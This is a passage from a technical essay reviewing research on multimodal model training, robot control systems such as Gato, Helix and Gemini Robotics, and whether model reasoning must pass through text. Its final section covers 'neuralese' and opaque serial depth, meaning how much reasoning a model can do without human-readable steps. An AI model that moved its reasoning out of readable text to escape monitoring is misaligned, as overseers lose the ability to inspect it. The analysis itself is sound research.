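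Late fusion doesn't have to mean a modular system, however. Developers can also train the encoder and the main model together from scratch, and the result satisfies claim 1. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, compared early fusion with this version of late fusion, so that neither design had the benefit of a ready-made part. Their study covers 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters. The standard training data consisted of 45% captioned images, 45% documents that mix text and images, and 10% plain text. They then fitted a formula for the final loss L:

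L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the main network, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Training an early-fusion model takes roughly 6·N·D operations, and training a late-fusion model takes additional operations for its encoder.

Early-fusion and late-fusion models reached almost the same loss when trained with equal compute. For both, the best achievable loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.049, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Early fusion had slightly lower loss in small models, but the gap closed as the models grew. For a given amount of compute, the best early-fusion model had fewer parameters and trained on more tokens, so it needs less compute to run after training. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. After further training on visual questions,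 early-fusion models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for late-fusion models of the same scale.

These results modestly support the single-network view. Removing the encoder doesn't hurt performance and somewhat reduces the compute the model needs, but it doesn't make the model much more capable. An encoder trained with the rest of the network seems to keep nearly all the information that the final loss depends on, as we'd expect from the argument for joint training. The exponent is also close to the −0.048 for OpenAI's text-only GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the losses cover different data, but there's no sign that mixing kinds of input makes a network improve much faster as compute grows.

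Reusing existing parts can still save a lot of training time. Shukor and colleagues also started some models from a language model that had already learned from more than 2 trillion tokens. Models trained from scratch caught up with these on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to 1 trillion to catch up on plain text and mixed documents. Starting from scratch may be more efficient overall if the language model's original training is counted. But a company that already has a good language model can reuse it without repeating that training, which helps explain why late fusion remains popular.

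Shukor and colleagues built models with eight experts per layer, where each token uses only one. The models did better when they learned which expert to use for each token than when the researchers reserved some experts for images and others for text. Even without reserved experts, many specialised in one kind of input, particularly in the first and last layers, while those in the middle layers handled more of a mixture. Mittal and colleagues had found that giving a network the correct division of labour in advance usually helps. Both findings can hold if separating images from text is only partly the correct division.

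### What language and vision do for each other

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, tested separately whether text helps a model learn from images and whether images help it learn from text, which a comparison of early and late fusion doesn't reveal. The standard model had a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Text and images shared its attention layers but had separate feed-forward layers, which process each position's vector on its own. The separate layers brought the total to 2.3 billion parameters. A frozen encoder prepared the images, so training wasn't fully end to end, but the researchers repeated the main tests on raw pixels and saw the same pattern.

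One experiment tested whether language helps vision by keeping the image data fixed at 50 billion tokens and adding between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. Scores on every group of visual questions rose with each addition. They rose most steeply on questions that require knowledge of the world or the reading of text and charts, which isn't surprising, because training on more text gives a model more factual knowledge. Image generation also improved, even without a text prompt, which is harder to explain by extra factual knowledge.

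In the reverse experiment, the researchers fixed the text at 50 billion tokens and added data for understanding images, and language scores fell slightly. They attribute this largely to the text in image datasets, since captions read differently from ordinary web pages. Training on image generation had little effect on language or visual understanding, but training on visual understanding clearly improved image generation.

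They also tested single concepts, using simple computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes. In one run, they removed every yellow object from the image-generation data but kept yellow objects in the captions and questions. The trained model could answer questions about yellow objects, yet it drew them no better than a model that had never seen the colour. The same was true of shapes. Size, number and spatial relations carried over in part from understanding to drawing, but almost nothing except a little counting carried over from drawing to understanding. However, a model that had drawn a colour or shape learned to recognise it faster once they restored the missing examples.

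Google planned for Pathways to use the same internal concept for every kind of input. In these small models, sharing attention layers wasn't enough to make a concept available for every use.

Another experiment shows that a slight improvement in text prediction isn't evidence that a network has learned about the world from images. The researchers trained models on equal amounts of text and images and measured perplexity, which is the number e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely tokens. Adding natural photographs made perplexity on text worse by 0.075, and adding video made it worse by 0.052. Adding pictures of a single solid colour improved it by 0.211, although such pictures can't teach a model much about the world. The researchers suggest that the two tasks help each other until the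 images become complex enough to compete with text for the network's limited capacity.

The effect of combining text and images also depends on which layers they share. When they shared everything, perplexity was 0.272 worse than in a text-only model. Giving each its own feed-forward layers while keeping attention shared made perplexity 0.211 better than in the text-only model. Separating attention as well reduced the improvement to 0.045, and it disappeared when nothing was shared. Sharing attention therefore seems to help, while sharing feed-forward layers seems to hurt. However, the test used deliberately simple data, and part of the advantage may come from the extra parameters that separate feed-forward layers add.

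The point at which images were added to training had a large effect on visual ability. The researchers trained each model on a total of 1 trillion tokens. Some models trained on text and images from the start, while others trained on text alone for up to the first 800 billion tokens. The longer the text-only phase, the worse the models became at nearly every visual task, while the benefit to language was small and soon levelled off. Models that started training on images late also directed less attention to them and relied more on the surrounding words, which the researchers call "vision laziness".

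Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reached a similar conclusion while developing its Kimi K2.5 model. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for the same number of tokens, mixing in a low proportion of visual data early worked better than adding a high proportion late. Developers often call this "early fusion" too, but here the term refers to when images are introduced during training, so it can also apply to a model with a separate encoder.

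Finally, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained four larger models on 2 trillion tokens each. Three were mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, of which about 1.5 billion are active for each token. The fourth was a dense model with 3.5 billion parameters. The full recipe used 70% language, 25% image understanding and 5% image generation. The other runs used a balanced mix of 50% language, 25% image understanding and 25% image generation.

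| Training run | Language accuracy | Visual understanding | Image generation (GenEval, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.482 |
| Balanced mix | 52.9% | 41.4% | 0.467 |
| Balanced mix, dense network | 52.0% | 40.5% | 0.459 |
| Balanced mix, images only after 60% of training | 51.8% | 40.7% | 0.471 |

The model trained with the full recipe generated images that matched their prompts slightly better than the balanced-mix model's did, with a fifth of the image-generation data. Its better language score is less surprising, because it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 1 trillion. The gaps are only a point or two, and each comes from a single run. The researchers didn't train a text-only model at this size, so we can't tell from the table whether learning from images made the larger networks better or worse at language.

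### Does seeing make a model better at reasoning?

There is now a lot of evidence that training a network on text can make it better at visual tasks, but this doesn't show that training on images makes it better at reasoning. For example, *X-Reasoner* (2025) describes a model that was trained to reason using text alone, then matched or beat earlier systems trained on multimodal data. Its advantage over the model it started from remained when the researchers removed questions that models could answer without looking at the image. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a narrower benefit from training a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on written reasoning. The model improved on visual problems that require reasoning, but hardly at all on recalling facts about a picture.

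*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) goes further, concluding from controlled experiments that core reasoning abilities are "a transferable, modality-agnostic foundation" that text-only training can provide. This is useful for building models that see, but it slightly weakens the case that learning from many kinds of input makes a network more capable. If text already teaches much of the reasoning that visual tasks need, it's less clear what images would add.

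To test whether learning from visual data improves more than visual skills, researchers must measure performance on problems without images. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images or a mixture. Adding video without captions slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every multimodal model did a little worse than the text-only one.

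Captions again seem to be the main source of the harm. Tong and colleagues measured how much the wording of several sets of captions differed from ordinary web text, and the sets that differed more did more harm. So images and language can share a network without much interference. But 520 billion tokens of video barely changed how well the network predicted text, which is disappointing if video contains a great deal that text leaves out. However, predicting web pages depends mostly on wording, so it may not reflect improvements in reasoning about physical situations.

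Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained early-fusion models of six sizes, with up to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion text tokens each. Some models also received up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and mixed documents. At the largest size, the average score on 16 text benchmarks was 44.8% without images and 46.0% with the most images.

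The clearest improvement was in spatial reasoning. Some of the questions described a maze or a map entirely in words, and the models trained on images answered these better, with a lead that grew with model size. On the whole spatial benchmark, the largest model trained with images finished at 41.4%, compared with 36.0% for the largest text-only model. Scores fluctuate during training, and the text-only model had scored 40.3% one checkpoint earlier. But the image-trained model also led when each model's last five checkpoints were averaged, by 41.5% to 37.4%, so the difference probably isn't only noise.

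Outside spatial reasoning, the results are much more mixed. With images added to its training, the largest model scored almost 4 points higher on school mathematics problems and more than 5 points higher on a test of short Python programs. It scored about the same on harder mathematics and about 4 points lower on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A general improvement in reasoning should raise scores more consistently. The image-trained model also had 30% more training tokens, including words in captions and documents, so some of its gains may come from the extra text.

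Wu and colleagues estimated how much multimodal data helped a model learn language. For each mixture of text and multimodal data, they calculated the total compute needed to match the text loss of a text-only model. With 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token, the model needed about 17% more compute. It would have needed 30% more if the multimodal data had not helped with language at all. The multimodal data therefore replaced some text, but using the same compute to train on text alone would have produced a better text model.

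Later stages of training have produced larger effects. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on visual problems raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning, by 4.1 points. Its scores on questions about sound and music rose too. Moonshot AI reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised Kimi K2.5's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 84.3% to 86.4%. The Kimi K2.5 result is the most encouraging evidence that vision improves reasoning, partly because the model was already strong.

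But neither result isolates the effect of visual input. The fine-tuning data in *Long Grounded Thoughts* contains long written chains of reasoning, from which a model can learn habits that help with any kind of problem, such as checking its work. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks also trains a model to work towards a correct answer. A fairer comparison would give a second model the same amount of training on equally difficult text problems.

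On this evidence, learning from images probably helps with reasoning about space, and it may help a little with other tasks. Nobody has shown that it makes a model much better at reasoning in general, but all the controlled pretraining experiments used networks far smaller than the leading models, and larger ones might behave differently. For now, the best reason to give a superhuman system many kinds of input is that some work requires them, as radiology and structural engineering require vision.

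### Is joining the senses enough?

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that today's multimodal approach is the wrong route to general intelligence. His 2025 essay in The Gradient, *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, starts from physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. People can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper because the game consists of symbols, but they can't sweep a floor that way.

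Spiegel suspects that language models rely on elaborate rules about symbols. For example, a model could learn to reject "The fridge is in the apple" from a rule about which words may fill which slots, without learning anything about the size of fridges. Training only rewards better prediction of the next token, and such rules may be easier to learn than a model of the world.

Spiegel thinks adding images doesn't solve this, because developers usually train a separate module for each kind of data and then join the modules through a common vector space. A vector in that space can't hold everything relevant to a concept, so the component that turns it into words or pictures has to fill in the rest, and different components may do so inconsistently. Even the division into "images" and "text" is an assumption, since people read with the same eyes they use for everything else. Developers can't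 rely on scale alone either, because no collection of recorded physical experience is as large as the internet's supply of text and pictures. Spiegel would prefer one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

This remedy is very close to the unified network. Much of the criticism applies to late fusion with pretrained parts, and Shukor and colleagues have shown that developers can drop the separate image encoder without losing performance. The results on word-only mazes also suggest that some spatial knowledge transfers from images to text in a network that learns from both. But the model that could recognise yellow but not draw it seems to have the kind of inconsistent concept Spiegel describes. Early fusion fixes the part of the problem that comes from separate encoders, though a shared network can still learn a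 concept separately for each use.

Perhaps the best reply is that rules about words may be enough to predict the next word, but they're much less use for predicting the next frame of a video. Tong and colleagues tested whether a model could predict what a moving camera would see next, given its current view and a movement command. This ability, which is at least a limited model of the physical world, came mainly from general training, particularly on video, and much less from data made for navigation.

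Spiegel's definition of general intelligence is also stricter than the one used here. A system could outperform the best mathematicians, lawyers and programmers without being able to untie a knot, so his argument would mainly limit a superhuman system's manual skills rather than rule the system out. His argument is stronger for laboratory science, where theory and handling things are hard to separate. The models in these experiments also fall short of what he asks for, because they learned to predict a camera's next view from recordings, whereas he wants a network that learns by acting and seeing what happens.

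## Can one network see, decide and act in robots, vehicles and games?

The networks in those experiments mostly had to predict or describe. A network that controls a robot, a car or a game character has to choose its movements on time, and each one changes what it sees next.

### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

The best-known early attempt is Gato, a transformer that Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind trained on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). With the same 1.2 billion weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

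Gato represents its inputs and actions as one sequence of tokens. Text tokens are numbered from 0 to 31,999, and images enter as patches. The software scales continuous quantities, such as the torque at a joint, to between −1 and 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, and adds 32,000 to the bin number. A scaled torque of 0.25 falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. To act, Gato reads the latest observation and predicts the tokens of the next action one at a time, as a language model predicts words. The software turns those tokens back into torques or button presses, the robot or game returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

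Gato learned to act by imitation. Specialist agents had already mastered most of the control tasks by trial and error, and Gato learned to predict their actions, mainly from episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert level. The training loss counted only text and actions, so Gato, unlike Schmidhuber's ONE, never had to predict what it would see next.

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale from 0% (random play) to 100% (the specialist for that task). It passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, which is impressive for one set of weights, but 50% is a low threshold for a system meant to replace the specialists. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games did so in 44, and in the other seven the agents that supplied its training data were below human level. At a fixed size, covering so many tasks seems to have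 reduced Gato's skill at each.

To see what carried over to new tasks, the researchers held four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of the network on a few demonstrations of each. Broad pretraining helped most on balancing a pole and on a simulated assembly task. Pretraining on similar mazes alone was enough for collecting apples in a 3D maze. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any of the pretrained ones.

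In Gato's training data, the real robot arm always stacked a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, less than three hours of data, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained on that task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato also received some simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may explain part of the gap.

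Soon after publication, Nando de Freitas, one of the senior authors, said on Twitter that the rest was mainly a matter of scale. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. The paper supported only a weaker claim. Among three sizes of network, the larger ones did better for the same amount of training, but the researchers measured this on tasks the networks had trained on. Even the largest network was small by the standards of 2022, because the researchers wanted it to control a robot in real time.

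### From camera image to motor command

Most general robot policies now start from a model that has already learned from text and images on the internet. Developers train it further to output movements and call the result a vision-language-action model. One cycle of control goes roughly like this:

1. Cameras deliver images and sensors report the angles of the joints. The model converts both into vectors and adds them to the tokens of an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf".
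2. The layers combine the three, so that the word "cup" can affect how the model processes the patches where the cup appears.
3. The model outputs a short series of movements called an action chunk, in effect a table with a row for each moment and a column for each joint. Some models produce it as tokens, like Gato, and others as continuous numbers.
4. The robot's software sends the rows to the motors or to a lower-level controller at a fixed rate. The cameras then supply new images.

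The training data usually comes from people operating the robot by remote control. If a person's recorded action is a and the model's prediction is â, training can minimise the squared error ‖â − a‖².

A low error on recordings doesn't guarantee good control. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of a T-step task, and any mistake puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it keeps going wrong. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of bad steps is about εT²/2. With one mistake in 10,000 steps and a task of 1,000 steps, that is 50 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake had no consequences. This is a worst case, because good policies recover from many errors, but they need training data that shows errors being corrected.

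Chunks make movement smoother, but they delay the robot's response to what it sees. *CLIFT* (2026) adapts one of Google's robot models to particular tasks on a humanoid. Each chunk covers 1.6 seconds, and the model plans the next one only after the robot has finished the current one. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the model can't respond until the next chunk.

A robot can move faster without reacting faster. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, by the robot maker Figure, describes compressing a chunk of actions to 80% of its length and playing it at the usual rate. The robot finishes sooner without retraining, but the model gets no more observations per chunk than before.

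### Why robots pair a slow model with a fast one

A large network stores more knowledge about the world than a small one but takes longer to run. Figure's *Helix* introduced a model that controls 35 joint movements in a humanoid's upper body, 200 times a second. This requires 7,000 numbers a second, far more than a large model could generate one token at a time on the robot's own low-power chips. The large model in Helix runs only seven to nine times a second. A hand moving at one metre a second travels about 12 centimetres between that model's updates, and half a centimetre between commands sent 200 times a second.

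Figure therefore divided the work. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction, then compresses the relevant information into a single vector. A controller with 80 million parameters uses the most recent vector to produce the movements. The controller also receives the camera images directly, so the vector doesn't have to record exactly where the cup is.

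The two parts train together and don't need to exchange text. Training uses errors in the movements to adjust the controller and, through the vector, the large model. Figure also offset the two parts' inputs during training by the delay they would have on a real robot, so the controller learned to work with slightly outdated guidance. Helix therefore comes close to a unified network, although the large model had already been trained on internet data and the controller's visual layers in simulation.

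Google DeepMind made nearly the opposite choice. Its *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a reasoning model that uses a separate action model as a tool, sending it instructions in ordinary language. To pack a suitcase for London, the reasoning model checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the action model to pack the rain jacket. Since only words pass between the two models, training can't trace the error in a clumsy grasp back to the reasoning model's weights.

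The action model can also write notes to itself before it moves, such as "move the gripper to the left". These notes considerably improved its performance on tasks with several steps. The researchers think this is because breaking a broad goal into short written steps uses what the model has already learned about language and images, and each short step is then easier to turn into movement than the whole goal.

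This is evidence against removing text from robot control yet. However, the comparison was between written reasoning and going straight to action, so we don't know how a model trained to do the same intermediate steps in its activations would have performed.

Both companies have since released successors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version that controls the whole body and adds a third network for balance, which runs 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network entirely in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Google released its successor in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system that still has separate reasoning and action models, but whose action model now controls a complete humanoid.

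| System | Slow part | Fast part | What passes between them | Trained together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix (2025) | Vision-language model, 7–9 times a second | Controller, 200 times a second | One vector | Yes |
| Helix 02 (2026) | Vision-language model | Controller, plus a balance network at 1,000 times a second | Vectors, then target joint positions | Balance network trained separately |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) | Reasoning model | Action model | Sentences | No |
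| Gemini Robotics 2 (2026) | Reasoning model | Action model | Tool calls | No |

Research groups have tried arrangements in between. *OpenHelix* (2025), a survey of systems that pair a large model with a controller, lists one in which the large model stays frozen and four in which developers fine-tune it by training a small set of added weights. All five pass vectors to the controller.

Google connects the parts more loosely, which makes them easy to exchange. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new reasoning model outperformed its predecessor whether it directed an action model on a real robot, an action model in simulation, or a person operating the robot by remote control. The new model processes continuous video and can plan the next step while the robot is still moving.

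It also shows why a faster system has to run underneath. When the model estimates when an event happens in a video, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for deciding when to start the next step, but not for catching a glass that slips off a kitchen worktop, which hits the floor in under half a second.

In its explanation of Helix 02, Figure argues against separate controllers for walking and grasping. Lifting something changes a robot's balance, and stepping forward changes what it can reach, so a robot that walks, stops and then grasps is slow and clumsy. Helix 02 still uses three networks, but they divide the work by speed rather than by limb. By Simon's rule of near-decomposability, this division should do little harm, because a planner that updates eight times a second probably doesn't need information about every correction at the ankle.

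### Generalists against specialists

A company's video of a robot loading a dishwasher is weak evidence of how often the robot succeeds. Helix 02 completed a four-minute sequence of 61 actions with no human help, but Figure's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. When Figure announced the first Helix, it described the robot picking up thousands of unfamiliar objects but gave no success rate.

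Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more useful. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, the researchers trained some versions on data from a single robot and others on data from all three of their robots (two with a pair of arms and one humanoid). They alternated between the versions when testing them on the same equipment. Adding the other robots' data generally helped. On tasks that only another robot had practised, the humanoid, which had the least data of its own, gained the most. The robot with the most data gained little until the researchers added a training method designed to align the movements of different bodies. Kaiser and colleagues saw a similar pattern with speech in their 2017 network.

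Figure reported a larger test with Helix 2.5 in September 2026. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot worked in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. It had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels until the corners lay within an inch of each other, or make a bed. Partial success counted as failure, as did any run in which a person had to step in for safety. The Russian commentator Леви reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

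One policy first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. The comparison policy had the same architecture, training settings and task-specific data, but started from random weights. It succeeded about 9% of the time. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. Still, Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and the evaluations were blind, which is more than most robot announcements offer.

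A rate of 56% can come from quite reliable individual movements. A robot that puts away each toy correctly 96% of the time will clear all 14 toys in only 56% of attempts, because 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56. (This is only an illustration, since the published rate covers all three chores.)

Figure trained the base model for Helix 2.5 from random weights, which makes it more unified than Helix 02, which started from an existing vision-language model. But the company then fine-tuned it for each chore and used one fixed version per chore in the tests. In that respect it is less unified, since the first Helix was supposed to do everything with a single set of weights. The result is good evidence for broad pretraining, but it doesn't show whether one final network could do all three chores as well.

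*Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (Dalal, 2025) argues for building some hierarchy into robot control instead of learning all of it end to end. Dalal suggests that scale alone may not be enough for robots because data is hard to get and mistakes on real hardware are dangerous. In one experiment, agents learned by trial and error on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. An agent that could choose from ready-made movements, such as a lift, and only had to fill in the details learned 43 of the tasks in three days, while one that had to produce raw motor commands learned 21.

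That result is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it appears, given a side experiment by Reed and colleagues. They trained a network of only 79 million parameters on all 50 Meta-World tasks without ready-made movements, by having it imitate a separate specialist trained for each task. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on average. The two experiments used different training methods, so the comparison isn't fair, but the second does show that one small network can hold all 50 skills. Ready-made movements make the skills easier to discover, which is similar to what Mittal and colleagues found when they gave a network the right division of labour.

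### Driving

Self-driving cars raise the same question, with simpler movements and much higher stakes. In the traditional design, one part (perception) turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A second part predicts where each object will go, and a third plans the car's path. The list may include a pedestrian but leave out that the person is staring at a phone, just as a transcript can leave out a speaker's tone. But engineers can check each part against recorded answers and apply fixed safety rules to the final plan.

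In 2024, Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, described a single-network alternative called EMMA, a research model based on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes in camera images, along with the route instruction and the car's recent movements as text, and writes the car's future positions as text. The same network can also list nearby objects or trace the layout of the road. Waymo's researchers found that training it on these tasks together gave better results than training a separate model for each, which fits the argument for joint training.

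But EMMA was a long way from replacing the traditional design. It could process only a few video frames at a time, had no input from lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation for a system that has to run in a car. The researchers also tested its planning on recorded drives, in which a bad plan never changes what happens next, so the tests couldn't reveal the compounding errors described above. Waymo's published crash statistics don't show how EMMA would handle such errors either, because they come from its robotaxi fleet, not from EMMA.

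### Games and virtual worlds

Data is much easier to collect in games, because a program can play thousands of rounds and restart after each failure. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, uses a Gemini model to follow instructions in 3D video games. It sees the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it can try a new game without access to the game's code. SIMA 2 is closer to Gato's original goal than most robot systems are. But success in games is limited evidence of how well an agent would control a robot, because a mistimed key press rarely does lasting damage and the agent doesn't have to balance a body.

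### Data, reaction time or architecture?

The strongest evidence points to the importance of data. The two policies in Figure's household test had the same architecture, and pretraining alone made one of them six times as successful. Figure's *Introducing Index* states that generalisation is a data problem, though the company built the dataset and so has an interest in saying this. Леви repeats the company's figure of about 35 minutes of new video every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. The first Helix learned from about 500 hours of remote-controlled movement. The two kinds of data aren't equivalent, because a video of a person folding a towel contains no motor commands for a robot, but the success in unfamiliar homes suggests that much of the knowledge carries over.

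More video won't make a large model run faster. Gato's developers kept the whole network small so that it could react quickly, while Figure and Google added a second, faster network. Faster chips may eventually make the second network unnecessary, although Parada concedes that even Google's newest humanoid system still needs to move faster.

It is harder to tell whether the architecture itself is a limit. The need for two speeds doesn't rule out a unified network, since Helix shows that the parts can be trained together. A direct test would compare an undivided network, a jointly trained pair and a separately trained pair on the same robot, with the same data and amount of computation. Figure's announcements of Helix and Helix 02 include no such test. Until someone runs one, the popularity of paired systems is better evidence about the computation needed to run large models on a robot than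 about what a single network could learn.

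## What is lost when a model's reasoning has to pass through text?

A robot's planner can send its controller a vector, but a language model working through a long problem has to keep turning its results into words. People who favour latent reasoning, where the steps stay in the network's activations, consider this very wasteful. How wasteful it is depends on what information the words have to carry, because information also passes between steps in other ways.

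### Tracing one step

Suppose a model with 94 layers is working out 17 × 24 + 9. It has written "17 × 24 =", and the product, 408, first appears in the output of layer 80.

At every position, the model computes vectors from each layer's activations and saves them in the key-value cache, so later positions can use them without recomputing them. But each layer can read only what the same layer saved at earlier positions. A later position therefore can't use the 408 until layer 81, which leaves 14 layers to add 9. If the model writes "408", the token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and all 94 layers can use it.

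Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat this restriction as the reason that long serial reasoning has to go through the chain of thought. The restriction hardly matters when the model is multiplying numbers and one token holds the whole result. It would matter more if the late layers held something hard to express in one token, such as a rough sense of which of six approaches to a proof looks most promising.

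### How narrow is the bottleneck?

The usual estimate compares how many bits a token and a hidden state can hold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* makes a similar comparison, quoted in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. That essay uses "neuralese" to mean latent reasoning in long recurrent chains that people can't read. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller hidden state and gets about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for the hidden state.

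Stored activations also carry information forward, so the arithmetic, though right, doesn't show that the model loses more than 99.9% of its thinking with every token. If a model has 32 layers and saves two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each, it stores 2 × 32 × 65,536 bits, or about 4.2 million, for every position. Many models save less, because parts of each layer share vectors. Only information going from the top of the network back to the bottom has to fit through the token.

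The figures for the hidden state and the token are both upper limits on useful information. A hidden state would use all 65,536 bits only if every possible pattern meant something different and later layers could tell them all apart. In practice, many of the numbers vary together and small differences have little effect. A token can also convey less than its maximum. For example, a model choosing between 16 equally likely tokens conveys only 4 bits with its choice.

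A language model that reasons through text still has its whole input, whereas the later parts of the voice assistant received only a transcript and couldn't recover the speaker's tone. Apart from rounding errors, the model's hidden state is a fixed function of its input and the text so far, so in principle the model can recompute anything in that state. The bottleneck therefore mostly wastes computation, without losing information about the world.

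Another reply discussed in the essay is that the vocabulary may already divide up the space of possible thoughts in the ways that matter. Starting each pass from a plain word might even help, by freeing the early layers for basic processing. The author, paraphrasing Drexler, still thinks it would be strange if "tokens that represent mouth noises" were the best language for machines that can handle rich vectors. That suspicion seems fair, but it doesn't establish how much a better language would help.

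### Counting the steps between words

Serial depth is a more useful measure of what is lost. It is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, usually counted between two points where the model writes its state as text. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers. *13 Arguments* counts five successive operations in each layer, three in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part, which makes 470 per forward pass. Each operation may involve a vast number of multiplications at once, but layer 50 can't start before layer 49 has finished. A 1,000-token chain of thought allows up to 470,000 steps in a row, but the model has to write a token after every 470.

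The number depends heavily on what counts as a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only simple operations on one or two numbers at a time, so adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps, first adding pairs of numbers, then pairs of the resulting sums, and so on. Counted this way, a pass through Google's Gemma 3 27B takes at most 11,662 steps, but this doesn't mean that Gemma is deeper than Qwen. They also work out how the longest path without a readable step grows in different designs. Here L is the number of layers, D the length of the hidden state, T the number of tokens and C the number of continuous thoughts. A continuous thought is a final hidden state that the network takes directly as its next input, in place of a token.

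| Design | Longest path without a readable step grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Any model that rereads and rewrites a lasting store of activations | No limit from L, T and D |

The third row assumes that people can't read the continuous thoughts. On the simpler count, a network as deep as Qwen3-235B performs 470 serial operations per pass, so 100 continuous thoughts would allow 47,000 operations without producing a word. The essay adapts a definition by the researcher Fabien Roger and sets the threshold for neuralese at 10,000 major serial operations with no human-readable step in between. A model this deep would cross that threshold on its 22nd consecutive pass without text, so a network that loops three or four times before each token wouldn't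 qualify.

### What is proved about depth and written steps

Some problems seem to need many steps in a row. One example is working out where five cups on a table end up after a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them. A person would follow the list from top to bottom.

Theorists study such problems by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT and majority vote). The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with its length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, review proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. The proofs assume that the transformer stores each number with about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. *Transformers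 in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what is practical.

The claim that one pass cannot track the cups rests on the conjecture that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰. Researchers widely accept this conjecture, but nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

They also concern inputs of unlimited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study regular languages, a class of problems that includes keeping track of the cups. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for up to 440,000. A limit that appears only after 440,000 instructions would affect few users.

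Written steps raise the limit because the network makes another pass for each one. The table shows what has been proved for transformers with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits per number. "Averaging" attention is a simplification in which the positions tied for the highest score share all the weight equally.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Attention assumed |
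|---|---|---|
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax, as in real models |
| About n | Everything that takes a simple computer about n steps, and nothing that takes much more than n² | Averaging |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Averaging |

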